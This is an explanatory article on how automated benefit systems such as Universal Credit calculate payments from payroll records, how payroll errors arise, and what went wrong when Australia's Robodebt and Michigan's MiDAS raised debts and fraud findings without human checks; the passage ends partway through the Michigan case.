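# Human review of income discrepancies in automated benefit systems

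## How benefit systems turn payroll records into payments

In human review of income discrepancies, benefit agency staff examine cases where two records of a person's income disagree, or where a record disagrees with what the person reported. Many agencies now use software to calculate payments from payroll or tax records. A wrong figure, date or period in those records causes a wrong payment or a false debt unless somebody notices it. Griffiths (2021), in *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making*, identifies Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom as leaders in this use of software, and describes the UK as the first country to design its single working-age benefit as a digital one. That benefit, Universal Credit, is a means-tested monthly payment to people in or out of work.

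### One month's award

A means-tested (or income-tested) benefit pays the full amount to people with little or no income, and less to people with higher incomes. In Universal Credit, the full amount, or maximum award, depends on the household. *House of Commons written question 40051* (Young and Timms, 2026) describes its parts: a standard allowance towards basic living costs, which varies with age and household, plus amounts for needs such as housing, children, disability and childcare.

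Earnings reduce the maximum award by a fixed rule. Some claimants may earn up to a set sum, the work allowance, before they lose anything. Above that sum the award falls at a constant rate, the taper, which is 55p for every £1. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the benefit, repeats the calculation for each assessment period, a calendar month whose start date depends on the day of the claim. Leaving aside savings, other income and deductions for old debts, the whole of it is:

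award = maximum award − 0.55 × (net pay − work allowance)

Pay below the work allowance does not reduce the award, and the award cannot go below zero. Net pay means pay after tax, National Insurance (the UK's social insurance contribution) and certain pension contributions, so for most employees this is their take-home pay.

For example, a lone parent who rents her home might have a maximum award of £1,100, net pay of £1,000 and a work allowance rounded to £400. DWP deducts 55 per cent of the £600 she earns above the allowance, which is £330, and pays her £770.

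The real figures are close to these. The official table *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* lists a monthly standard allowance of £424.90 for a single person aged 25 or over and a further £303.94 for a child born on or after 6 April 2017. Together these come to £728.84, so £371.16 in help with rent would bring this parent to the same £1,100.

| | Stylised month | At 2026/27 rates |
|---|---|---|
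| Maximum award | £1,100.00 | £1,100.00 |
| Net pay | £1,000.00 | £1,000.00 |
| Work allowance | £400.00 | £427.00 |
| Pay that counts | £600.00 | £573.00 |
| Deduction at 55% | £330.00 | £315.15 |
| Award | £770.00 | £784.85 |

The £427 allowance applies to people who get help with housing costs through Universal Credit; those who get none have a higher allowance of £710, according to the government's guide *Universal Credit*. Many workers have no allowance. Turn2us' *Universal Credit income* explains that a claimant must be responsible for a child, or the claimant or their partner must have a limited capability for work through illness or disability. Without an allowance, the taper starts at the first pound of pay, so £1,000 of pay would take £550 off a £1,100 award. Rates change each spring. In *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates*, McFadden (2026) announced rises of 3.5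 per cent for most working-age benefits, mainly from 12 April 2027, and a somewhat larger rise for the standard allowance.

The formula also shows how much a payroll error costs a claimant. For the parent in the simplified example month, every £100 that a payroll clerk adds by mistake reduces her award by £55, until recorded pay reaches £2,400 and the award falls to zero. Someone who earns £200 and has a £400 allowance loses nothing from the same £100 mistake, and probably nobody will ever find it.

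### From payslip to payment

*Universal credit and employee pay*, a guide from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), uses the example of a claimant called Sarah. She claimed on 25 May, so her first assessment period runs from 25 May to 24 June. Her payday is the 16th. Suppose she is also the parent in the stylised month.

On or before 16 June, her employer sends HMRC, the tax authority, an electronic return called the Full Payment Submission. The return contains the payment date and her pay, tax and National Insurance for the pay period and for the year so far. UK employers have had to report pay this way since 2013, under a system called Real Time Information (RTI).

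HMRC sends the data to DWP four times a day, first at about 3am and last at about 9pm, according to Revenuebenefits' *Universal credit*, a guide to the rules. Each transfer includes submissions with that day's payment date and any late ones. If Sarah's employer files at 10pm, DWP receives the report on the 17th, which does her no harm. But the general rule counts pay in the assessment period in which DWP receives the report, so if someone's period ended that night, pay from two paydays could count in the next one.

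The figure then goes into a DWP database called Real Time Earnings. After the assessment period closes on 24 June, the software applies the formula to Sarah's £1,000 of net pay, and DWP posts a statement to her online account. DWP pays her £770 about a week later. Sarah does not have to send in her payslip, and no official has to look at it before she is paid.

Self-employed people, and employees whose employers are outside RTI, report their own earnings. For everyone else, the RTI figure takes precedence over anything the claimant reports. If an RTI employer sends nothing, DWP starts from nil earnings. Sarah would then get £1,100, which is £330 too much, and the calculation would look the same as in a month when she had no work.

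The regulations let DWP set the RTI figure aside if it thinks an employer is unlikely to report accurately or on time, if the information is materially wrong or does not fit the legal definition of earnings, or if no information has arrived and a reporting failure is the likely reason. An official must then decide the earnings figure using whatever evidence DWP thinks fit. DWP's guidance, *Real Time Information*, reserves this for "exceptional circumstances". Revenuebenefits finds it unclear how DWP applies the exceptions in practice, but thinks DWP usually relies on the RTI figure.

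### Live calculation, later match and alert

Universal Credit uses the payroll record to set each month's payment, so an error in the record affects the claimant within weeks.

In other schemes, the agency pays based on an estimate or the claimant's report, then later compares the claim with annual tax records. UK tax credits, which topped up the incomes of working people and families before Universal Credit, worked broadly like this. Under the 1999 version, claimants forecast their earnings for the year ahead, and Griffiths reports that this led to significant overpayments. From 2003, the government reconciled awards with actual earnings once a year. Overpayments and underpayments became less common but continued.

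A yearly correction can hurt because the agency discovers an overpayment after the family has already spent the money. Suppose a claimant forecasts earnings of £12,000 but earns £15,000. At the 55 per cent taper from the example above (tax credits had their own rates), the agency overpays by 55 per cent of £3,000, or £1,650. A live calculation would have taken £137.50 off each month's payment as the extra wages came in. A match against a yearly total also doesn't show in which months the person earned the money.

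In an alert design, the comparison sends a case to a member of staff, who decides what to do, and no payment changes automatically. Universal Credit has a similar feature. When two calendar-monthly wages appear in one assessment period, the service will usually open a dispute automatically, according to DWP, and staff have to refer the case by hand when it does not. DWP also compares records held by different bodies, known as data matching, to look for undeclared income, savings and partners. An alert can be wrong without anyone losing money, provided that the person who receives it investigates before acting.

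Most of these systems apply fixed rules. Parliament and ministers set the taper and the allowances, and anyone can reproduce the deduction from a payslip. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past cases, is used mainly to select cases for staff to examine. In 2021 Griffiths described a DWP "transaction risking" system, based on algorithms and profiling tools, as still under construction. Most of the errors that concern reviewers here arise when fixed-rule software does correct arithmetic on a wrong input.

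### Why agencies automated

Saving money was a large part of the reason for Universal Credit's digital design, which Griffiths traces to the spending cuts of the 2010s. Ministers hoped that online claims and automatic payment would reduce administrative costs and free staff to help the claimants with the most complicated lives. DWP closed 100 Jobcentres, about 15 per cent of its estate, between 2016 and 2018. The savings were slow to appear, and by 2018 the benefit cost four times as much to run as originally forecast.

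The other main argument was accuracy, and it came from experience with tax credits. If payments followed actual wages every month, nobody would have to estimate a year's income, and nobody should get a large bill at the end of the year. Claimants wouldn't have to send in wage slips, or close and reopen claims as they moved in and out of work. Ministers also wanted people to see quickly what an extra shift was worth to them.

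It is doubtful that the change reduced error much. DWP overpaid 9.4 per cent of Universal Credit awards in 2019/20, worth £1.7 billion, compared with a record of 9.7 per cent for tax credits. These rates cover all fraud and error, so they do not isolate the effect of the payroll feed, but they give little evidence that the problem was solved.

Automation has a stronger record of handling large numbers of claims. After the first Covid-19 lockdown in March 2020, 3.7 million people applied for Universal Credit, around seven times the usual number, and DWP paid more than nine in ten eligible claims in full and on time. Neil Couling, the civil servant in charge, credited the automated features. Griffiths adds that 10,000 Universal Credit staff, and thousands of civil servants from elsewhere, were processing new claims by hand.

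It is unclear whether claimants prefer monthly or annual calculation. When Griffiths and her colleagues interviewed 90 claimants in 53 households in 2018 and 2019, many of those who had received tax credits said the annual system was easier to understand and manage because it generally fixed their payments for a year. Universal Credit payments could change whenever wages or paydays did. Monthly calculation should still appeal to anyone who has had to repay a year's overpayment. The sample was small and came from areas that were among the first to get the full digital service, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate what share of claimants prefer each system. The government abolished tax credits on 5 April 2025, according to Working Families' *Universal Credit*.

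### Where a person can step in

The first chance to correct an error comes before payment. Suppose Sarah's employer types £1,900 instead of £1,000. The deduction becomes £825 and the award £275, which is £495 too low. The statement appears about a week before the money, so the error can still be corrected before she loses anything if she spots it or an official notices that her pay has nearly doubled. DWP has told Revenuebenefits that it can usually correct an award in time for the normal payment date when a wage has been recorded in the wrong period, if the claimant gets in touch quickly. But a week is not long, and the claimant has to know roughly what the right figure would be.

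The agency has a second chance to ask about a discrepancy before it takes adverse action, which means any decision to reduce, suspend, end or reclaim a benefit. DWP's guidance on missing reports shows how easily an agency can act before it asks. If expected earnings are not reported in one assessment period, DWP pays the claimant as if they had earned nothing. If the earnings are still missing at the end of the next period, which DWP staff call "double zero", DWP suspends the claim until someone reports them, and asks the claimant whether there were any wages in the two periods. In Sarah's case, the first month's £330 would become an overpayment and her next payment would stop, perhaps because of a payroll failure she knew nothing about. A call to her employer before the suspension might have resolved the discrepancy.

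Staff can still correct the figure after a complaint, but by then the claimant may have been short of money for weeks. Sarah would send in payslips or bank statements, and staff would check the gross pay, deductions, pay dates and pay frequency against the RTI data. If they could not resolve the dispute, they would refer it to a specialist RTI Support Team. LITRG understand this route to be separate from the formal appeal process. They suggest that claimants consider asking at the same time for a mandatory reconsideration, the official review that comes before an appeal to a tribunal, so that they do not miss its deadline. Some households in the study Griffiths drew on waited many months for an answer, and the staff they spoke to often could not explain how the software had calculated the payment.

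## Identifying the errors that the calculation cannot detect

An official who recalculated Sarah's £275 award by hand would get £275 again, because he would apply the same formula to the £1,900 her employer entered by mistake. To find the error, he needs evidence from outside the calculation, such as a payslip.

In Sarah's case the input is wrong. An award can also be wrong because DWP counts a correct figure in the wrong month, or because the software applies a rule that does not match the law. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal these errors either, so the official would need a record of dates to find the wrong month and the regulations to find the wrong rule.

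### The wrong month and the wrong rule

Todd and West (2019), in *More than just a tax issue*, give the example of Jennifer, whose assessment periods start on the 18th. Her employer pays her on 15 July but does not send the report until 19 July. DWP therefore counts no earnings for the period ending on 17 July and two wages for the next.

If Jennifer had the same figures as the parent in the stylised month, DWP would pay her £1,100 and then £220. Two normal awards would total £1,540, so she would be £220 worse off. This loss is 55 per cent of the £400 allowance, which she could not use in a month without earnings. Every amount in the record would be accurate, and a later check against her annual pay would find no error. Some pay cycles cause similar double counting even when the employer reports on time.

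Jennifer's case is either a timing fault or a fault in the rule, depending on how one reads the regulations. DWP read them as counting pay when the report arrives, and claimants challenged that reading in the High Court in 2019.

A wrong rule is hard to find by looking for odd cases, because it affects everyone in the same position alike. Testers who share the programmers' misreading of the rule will pass the software. DWP recognises some faults of this sort. Its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), which explains the department's error statistics, has a category for annual increases that the State Pension computer system applied incorrectly. Staff guidance can also be wrong. According to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026), a parliamentary committee has asked DWP for an update on carers affected by its inaccurate guidance on averaging earnings.

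### How a payroll record goes wrong

Todd and West's example of a mistyped amount is £2,000 entered for £1,000, which would cut the stylised parent's award from £770 to £220, and she would probably notice. If a clerk swaps two digits and enters £1,091 for £1,019, the parent loses £39.60, and a little overtime would also trigger any alert sensitive enough to catch that 7 per cent change in pay. An employer can also report the right pay but the wrong tax, which DWP's staff guidance, *Surplus, fluctuating and irregular earnings plus payment cycles*, includes among incorrect reports.

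A report can go missing after the employer has sent it. DWP uses the National Insurance number, a personal reference number for tax and benefits, to link earnings to a claim. If HMRC cannot match a report to a number, DWP never receives the earnings data. Earnings can also be reported twice. An employer that changes its payroll software might send June's wages again under a new payroll number, so the claimant appears to have a second job.

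The date on which an employer actually paid wages is sometimes the wrong date to report. Todd and West describe workers whose contractual payday, 31 August, fell on a bank holiday, so their employer paid them on Friday 28 August. HMRC tells employers to report the contractual date in this situation, but they do not appear to be obliged to do so. If the employer reports the 28th, a claimant whose assessment period runs from 29 July to 28 August has both July's and August's wages counted in that period.

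One wrong digit in a National Insurance number could attach a stranger's wages to a claim. Software designed to check other fields in the RTI record could still tell the stranger from the claimant. Each record contains nearly 200 fields, including name, date of birth and address, according to medConfidential (2020), a privacy campaign group.

Payroll staff may also forget to record that an employee has left. If the next payroll run includes her, DWP counts wages she never received. If the reports stop instead, the end of the job can look like a missing report, and the "double zero" rule could suspend her benefit just after she has lost her wages.

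A person who reports pay by hand may enter gross pay instead of net pay. If gross pay is £1,200 and net pay is £1,000, the mistake costs her £110. Repaid work expenses do not normally count as earnings, so if her employer puts £80 of repaid train fares through the payroll as wages, she loses £44.

| Fault | Sign that software could flag | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
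| Mistyped amount | Pay far from recent months, or out of step with the year-to-date total | Payslip and bank credit | Claimant, employer |
| Missing report | No pay from an employer that reported last month | Payslip; filing receipt; list of unmatched reports | Claimant, employer, HMRC |
| Duplicate report | Two equal payments on the same date | Bank statement; payroll ledger | Claimant, employer |
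| Wrong pay date | Two monthly wages in one assessment period | Contract; bank credit; time HMRC received the report | Claimant, employer, HMRC |
| Two people confused | Name or date of birth that does not fit the National Insurance number | Identity documents; staff record | Claimant, employer |
| Job has ended | Pay after a leaving date, or reports that stop without one | Leaving certificate (P45); final payslip | Claimant, employer |
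| Gross pay or expenses counted | Self-reported pay equal to gross pay in RTI; pay above the usual wage by a small odd sum | Itemised payslip; expenses claim | Claimant, employer |

DWP initially holds none of the evidence that would settle whether there is an error. The signs of an error also have innocent explanations, since a doubled wage may be a bonus and an unfamiliar employer may be a new job.

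A second official record can help to separate innocent cases from the others. HMRC stopped Child Benefit for thousands of families because travel data suggested that they had left the country. It has since restored about 17,000 claims and found 1,109 claimants, just under 5 per cent of those whose payments it had stopped, to be non-compliant, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). In another 5,600 cases, nobody had answered HMRC's letters or calls, and it deemed those families to have left, though silence seems weak evidence of that. HMRC has brought back an early check of payroll tax records to see whether the parent is working in the UK.

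### What DWP's error estimates measure

DWP estimates fraud and error each year by reviewing a random sample of claims. For the financial year ending March 2026, it reviewed 3,998 Universal Credit claims, about 0.07 per cent of those in payment. A reviewer first compares the records DWP already holds and looks for mistakes by officials. The reviewer then interviews the claimant, usually by telephone, for half an hour to two hours, and asks for bank statements covering the payment under review. If the claimant stops responding, DWP ends the claim and usually counts the case as fraud.

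This check is much more thorough than the one an ordinary award gets. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports that it found overpayments of 8.5 per cent of Universal Credit spending, or £6.72 billion, and underpayments of 0.4 per cent, or £350 million. About 21 claims in 100 were overpaid and 2 in 100 underpaid. The overpayment rate was 9.5 per cent the year before, but the fall was not statistically significant.

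Earnings account for 1.8 percentage points of the 8.5 per cent overpaid, which is roughly a fifth of all overpayments and about £1.4 billion. Of that, 1.5 points is suspected fraud, mostly by self-employed people who under-declared their income. The remaining 0.3 points or so, about £240 million, covers all overpayments caused by honest mistakes about earnings. Underpayments due to earnings round to 0.0 per cent of spending, which on a £79.2 billion benefit could still be almost £40 million.

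It would be natural to conclude that payroll mistakes hardly matter. The trouble is that DWP's categories have no obvious place for them.

"Claimant error" means that the claimant gave inaccurate or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, with no sign of fraud. "Official error" means that DWP, a local authority or HMRC paid the wrong amount through a failure to act, a delay or a mistaken assessment, "to which no one outside of that department has materially contributed." Suppose Sarah's employer reports her earnings as £500 instead of £1,000, and DWP overpays her by £275. The overpayment does not fit the definition of official error, because her employer is outside the department and caused the mistake. Sarah gave no information, but a reviewer might decide that she should have noticed the mistake and told DWP, and call it claimant error. DWP's glossary of reasons for errors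 has no heading for employers.

If Sarah had sent in her payslip and nobody had acted on it, the case would count as official error, even though the payroll mistake would be the same. DWP reclassifies a claimant's error when the office responsible already had the true facts. The National Audit Office, which audits DWP, thinks DWP applies this principle inconsistently. Its *Report on Accounts* (2026) repeats an objection made since 2018–19, that DWP sometimes blames claimants for misreporting income from other benefits when DWP's own records show what they receive. DWP estimates that failures to count such income led to £62 million of overpayments in 2025–26.

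Mistakes that cost the claimant money are harder still to find in the figures. DWP's fraud and error statistics count underpayments only if they are official error. Underpayments caused by claimants' own mistakes are published separately as "unfulfilled eligibility". The National Audit Office puts these at £3.7 billion across all benefits. An underpayment that results from an employer overstating earnings might be counted as unfulfilled eligibility, or might not appear in either publication.

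The worst cases may never reach a reviewer, because a large enough payroll error reduces an award to zero and DWP samples only claims in payment. On average, 8.3 per cent of Universal Credit claims have a nil award. DWP calculates that doubling the error rate in this group would have an effect of only 0.1 per cent of spending, but doubling may be too small an increase to test, because an overstated wage can itself put a claim in the group.

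### How often payroll reports are wrong

Neither HMRC nor DWP appears to publish an estimate of how many Universal Credit awards are wrong because of late, missing or incorrect RTI reports. The few figures that exist have different denominators, and the two sides of the argument tend to quote them against each other.

In 2017, HMRC's *Real Time Information programme post implementation review report* found a "proportionately small number" of data quality problems and mismatches in a system covering more than 40 million employees and pensioners. Todd and West point out that even a small proportion of 40 million is a lot of people.

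The most useful official numbers come from letters that Stephen Timms, then chair of the Work and Pensions Committee, obtained in July 2021. Employers first reported 6.5 per cent of employments without a National Insurance number. HMRC tries to find the missing number and notify the employer, and about half of these employments later had a matching number. Of individual payments, 0.75 per cent lacked a valid number, which Timms put at about 325,000 returns a month. The Treasury replied in *RTI Earnings and Universal Credit* (2021) that it had not assessed the resulting overpayments, and that DWP could not hold data on unmatched earnings. HMRC had not analysed whether the problem was more common in casual or low-paid work, where more Universal Credit claimants would be expected.

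By 2025 Timms was a DWP minister answering such questions himself. In *Social Security Benefits*, Timms (2025) described the number of data errors as "very small" and added that DWP upheld fewer than 1 per cent of processed RTI disputes in the customer's favour. The dispute figure is poor evidence that data errors are rare, because it covers only people who noticed a problem and pursued it. The low success rate could mean that most of them were mistaken, or that DWP rarely upholds disputes even when they are valid.

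In another answer, DWP told Parliament that 99.8 per cent of the returns supporting Universal Credit claims over 12 months were "found to be correct". An MP then asked how many claimants had been paid wrongly in the latest month. DWP replied that it had received around 29 million returns in a year and corrected errors as part of normal business. If both answers cover the same period, 0.2 per cent is about 58,000 returns. It is very unlikely that anyone checked the other 28.9 million against payslips, so "correct" may mean little more than "not shown to be wrong".

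Journalists have published much higher error rates, which the government disputes. The Spectator's *Revealed* (2025) gives a monthly rate of about 5 per cent and cites freedom of information requests suggesting up to 8 per cent, or 2.5 million records. If 2.5 million records are 8 per cent of the total, the total is about 31 million a month, roughly the whole UK payroll. Universal Credit receives only 2.4 million returns a month (29 million a year), and the error rate for claimants may differ from the rate for all employees. Simmons, also in The Spectator, argues that many delays arise inside HMRC while it works out whose earnings a report contains. If so, counting employers' late submissions would miss those delays.

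The Spectator also reports a survey by the shop workers' union Usdaw. Of 1,265 members who said that they claimed Universal Credit, 23 per cent had experienced problems because DWP had the wrong pay or date for their household. The magazine takes this as a sign that even its own error rates may be too low. That does not follow, because the survey counts people who have ever had a problem and the other rates are monthly. If each month carried an independent 1 per cent chance of an error, the share of claimants with at least one after 26 months would be:

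1 − 0.99²⁶ ≈ 23%

At an error rate of 5 per cent a month, about 74 per cent of claimants would receive a wrong payment at some point. Errors probably cluster among careless employers, so the real calculation is more complicated, and union members who answer a survey are not a random sample of claimants. Some of the complaints also concerned supermarket workers paid every four weeks, whose payroll records may have been accurate. Still, the survey is compatible with a monthly rate far below 5 per cent, and even a rate that low would leave many people with a wrong payment at some point.

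DWP could narrow the range through its existing reviews by having reviewers compare the RTI figure with the bank statements and record when the employer or HMRC caused the difference. If a third of the 3,998 sampled claims had earnings from a job, reviewers would expect to find about 3 wrong reports at an error rate of 0.2 per cent and about 67 at 5 per cent. They could distinguish between those two rates with this sample, but could not measure the lower one precisely.

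## What happened when discrepancies became debts without a check

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients because their declared income did not match tax records. Its benefit agency told people to explain these discrepancies without investigating them first. From 2013 to 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency went further and classified discrepancies as fraud. Staff at both agencies also examined similar cases, in Australia before the scheme began and in Michigan alongside the software, which gives some idea of how much the missing checks mattered.

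### How staff handled mismatches before 2015

The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid Australian benefits under the name Centrelink. Each year the tax office told DHS how much each employer had paid each worker. But benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, which a yearly total does not show.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described how DHS used to handle these mismatches. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview. Each year, DHS selected the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to give details of individual payments. DHS might raise a debt only after these checks.

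Officers did sometimes use income averaging, spreading a yearly total evenly over the fortnights. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes it as a fallback when a full investigation had failed to show how much of the income was earned while the person was on benefit. Recipients often agreed that the average was close to what they had earned. Few overestimates of income came to light and even fewer complaints were made, although people who cannot tell how an agency calculated a debt are unlikely to complain about the method.

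The manual system's weakness was its limited capacity. In November 2014 a DHS manager wrote that the latest year's data had produced 260,000 matches and that the department could review about 30,000 (the Royal Commission's figure is lower). DHS also had 866,857 unexamined matches from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, which would have taken staff about 29 years to clear at 30,000 a year.

Officers had already taken the most promising 20,000 or so files from each year, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. Many of the remaining discrepancies may have had innocent explanations or been too small to pursue. DHS officials nevertheless expected savings approaching A$1 billion over four years.

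### The checks that DHS removed

In April 2014 Jason Ryman, a DHS director, summed up the idea behind the scheme when he asked in an email "why do we need to seek additional verification" before using data from a trusted source. DHS began to treat the tax figure as its main evidence of earnings and to raise debts from it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.

| Step | Before 2015 | Under Robodebt |
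|---|---|---|
| Choosing files | About 20,000 a year, with the strongest signs of overpayment | Initially 866,857 past discrepancies; later years added |
| Looking for an explanation | Officer read the file and contacted the recipient | Recipient had to explain the figure, usually online |
| Getting payroll details | Officer could require them from the employer | Recipient had to find them |
| Averaging | Limited use, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic when DHS had no other figure that it accepted |
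| Years under review | One at a time | Several, going back about five years |

The recipient now had to disprove the debt, and was usually in a worse position than DHS to do so. DHS could legally demand information from employers, but recipients could not, and a former employer might have closed down or might refuse to help. DHS had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months, but in its letters it asked about earnings from as long as five years before. It left its compliance telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online, and told its officers to send callers back to the website.

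The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefit policy, had seen the problem early. In November 2014, one of its officials, David Mason, advised that averaging "does not accord with legislation, which specifies that employment income is assessed fortnightly." He could not see how the government would defend such debts in court, particularly when DHS could get the real figures from employers. In December, an in-house lawyer reached a similar conclusion but worded it more cautiously.

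The proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 did not include this warning. It did not mention averaging, and it stated that DHS would not change how it assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled the DSS officers who were preparing the proposal. It also found that in 2017 Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission called both acts corrupt conduct and cleared the four other people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities and did not refer anyone for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

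### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, declaring no earnings. Her employer reports A$26,000 to the tax office, so DHS has a discrepancy of A$26,000 even though all her declarations were correct.

Averaging divides the total by 26:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

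In a simplified benefit, she may have A$150 a fortnight before she loses anything (the free area), and the taper is 50 per cent. For each fortnight on benefit, the software calculates an overpayment of:

0.50 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$5,525, and she owes none of it. DHS also added a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a recovery fee, to many debts. With the penalty, her bill would be A$6,077.50.

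By contrast, a man might earn the same wage as her for 13 fortnights while on benefit and hide it, then neither work nor claim for the rest of the year. This example assumes that the full benefit is A$700 a fortnight. Because he earned A$2,000 a fortnight, he was entitled to nothing and owes back all the benefit he received.

| | Woman who worked, then claimed | Man who worked while claiming |
|---|---|---|
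| Actual earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Debt calculated by averaging | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| Debt actually owed | A$0 | A$9,100 |

Averaging gives both the same debt, which is too high for her and too low for him. Mason's advice had mentioned errors in both directions. DHS's own tests also gave reason for caution. When an analyst applied averaging to 2010–11 data, 94 per cent of cases produced an overpayment, and another DHS document recorded that averaging increased debts by about 13 per cent.

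The woman could disprove her debt with her last payslip, if she still had it. A payslip from the end of the thirteenth fortnight showing year-to-date pay of A$26,000 would account for all the income in the tax record, leaving none to spread over her months on benefit. A dated list of payments from her employer would prove the same thing. Bank statements would show 13 wage payments and then none, but they are slightly weaker evidence because an employer can pay into another account.

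Her leaving date alone would also have been enough. If DHS had spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights she worked, it would have found A$2,000 in each and nothing afterwards. But employers only had to tell the tax office which financial year the pay belonged to, and many recipients worked irregular hours. Even with the right start and end dates, an officer would need the individual payments for a casual worker who earned A$900 one fortnight and A$100 the next.

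In some cases the evidence may already have been in DHS's files. A long-serving Centrelink worker alleged in January 2017 that staff "are not allowed to check the results" against documents the person or employer had already sent. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compiled from the inquiry's findings by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes the allegation. The worker also described double-counted income, which could happen when the software failed to match two versions of an employer's name. The government publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, but DHS had by then recognised the need for a manual check. The inquiry took this as tacit confirmation that some of the complaints were right.

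### When the recipient did not reply

If someone did not answer the letter, the software averaged the tax figure and DHS raised a debt. DHS had good reason to expect this to happen often, because only about 40 per cent of people made contact in its 2015 pilots. According to the inquiry, the pilots implied that 60 per cent of the planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaged income. DHS expanded the scheme without a proper evaluation.

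As with HMRC's Child Benefit letters, a person's failure to reply proved little. DHS sent letters to the addresses or online accounts in its records, but many of the people it wrote to had stopped receiving benefits years earlier. Some had moved, and others no longer checked the account or did not realise they had to do anything.

Replying could also lead to a false debt. The website asked people to confirm the employer's name and the total earned in the period. If the woman in the example truthfully confirmed A$26,000, the software would average it. Nothing on the screen warned her of this.

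In September 2016 DHS moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of manual reviews previously done in a year. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts that came from averaging.

DHS gave current recipients 28 days to arrange repayment before withholding part of their benefit. Debt collectors could contact former recipients, and some people first learned of the debt this way. DHS could also order the tax office to hand over former recipients' refunds, and software generated most of these orders too. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after DHS raised debts against them.

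People could ask DHS to review a debt and then go to a tribunal, but the notices did not explain the calculation, so it was hard to know what to challenge. Several tribunal members set debts aside because averaging could not prove what a person had earned in a fortnight. DHS corrected those cases but kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily find out that someone had won.

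The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation might have stopped the scheme, but DSS falsely told him that DHS had adjusted the proposal to meet the legal concerns raised in 2014. He reported in April that the system's rules reflected the law. Most reviews came later, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives 220,439 before 2017 and 928,751, about 81 per cent of the total, under the two versions that followed.

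The scheme also saved less work than DHS had hoped. The online system failed so often that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

### Refunds, compensation and reforms

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. DHS reduced Masterton's debt to zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. In September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period reported. The minister announced the end of debts based solely on averaging. Shortly afterwards, in November, the government settled the Amato case, and the court declared that averaged data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

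After further legal advice in May 2020, the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel another A$1.751 billion of debts. Together, these sums exceeded the A$1.7 billion it had expected to save over five years from the whole package of measures. The refunds do not measure how often Robodebt was wrong, because the government cancelled every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, including any that payslips would have confirmed, and nobody checked with employers which debts were correct.

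Recipients had also begun a class action in November 2019. The government settled it a year later, and claimants received about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed in 2024 and negotiated a larger settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the successor to DHS. The new settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

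The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average would be A$3,800 if all of them qualified. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, some 13 years after the first pilots.

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and rules that outside experts could examine. It also recommended a body to audit such systems and a policy of normally pausing debt recovery during a dispute. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations at least in principle, but refused a separate request to remove the special secrecy of Cabinet documents.

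Proposals to Cabinet must now state whether they need a change in the law, which addresses the omission in 2015. But in November 2024, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* still listed the legal framework, the audit body and the debt recovery policy as "ongoing". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that, in the same month, officials from the employment department told the Ombudsman about potentially unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' benefits under a different compliance system. That system had automatically cancelled payments to 45 people.

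### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Robodebt left no estimate of how many debts a person would have caught, but Michigan has figures that come closer to one. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to compare what claimants and employers reported. According to Government Technology, MiDAS issued fraud findings without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, in cases dating back to 2007.

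Northern Express describes the case of one of the accused, a woman named Martin. She had a part-time job while claiming unemployment benefit and had to report her pay every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she divided the amount by two. The employer reported what she had earned in each week. The figures differed, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. She won her case a year and a half after receiving the letter, and learned the details of the accusation only near the end.

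Her mistake was a small version of Robodebt's. Suppose she earned US$260 in one week and US$140 in the next, and reported US$200 for each. She under-reported by US$60 in the first week and over-reported by the same amount in the second. The benefit for each week might need a small correction. But an official who added the two weeks together would find that she had earned and reported the same total, US$400, which makes an attempt to hide income unlikely.

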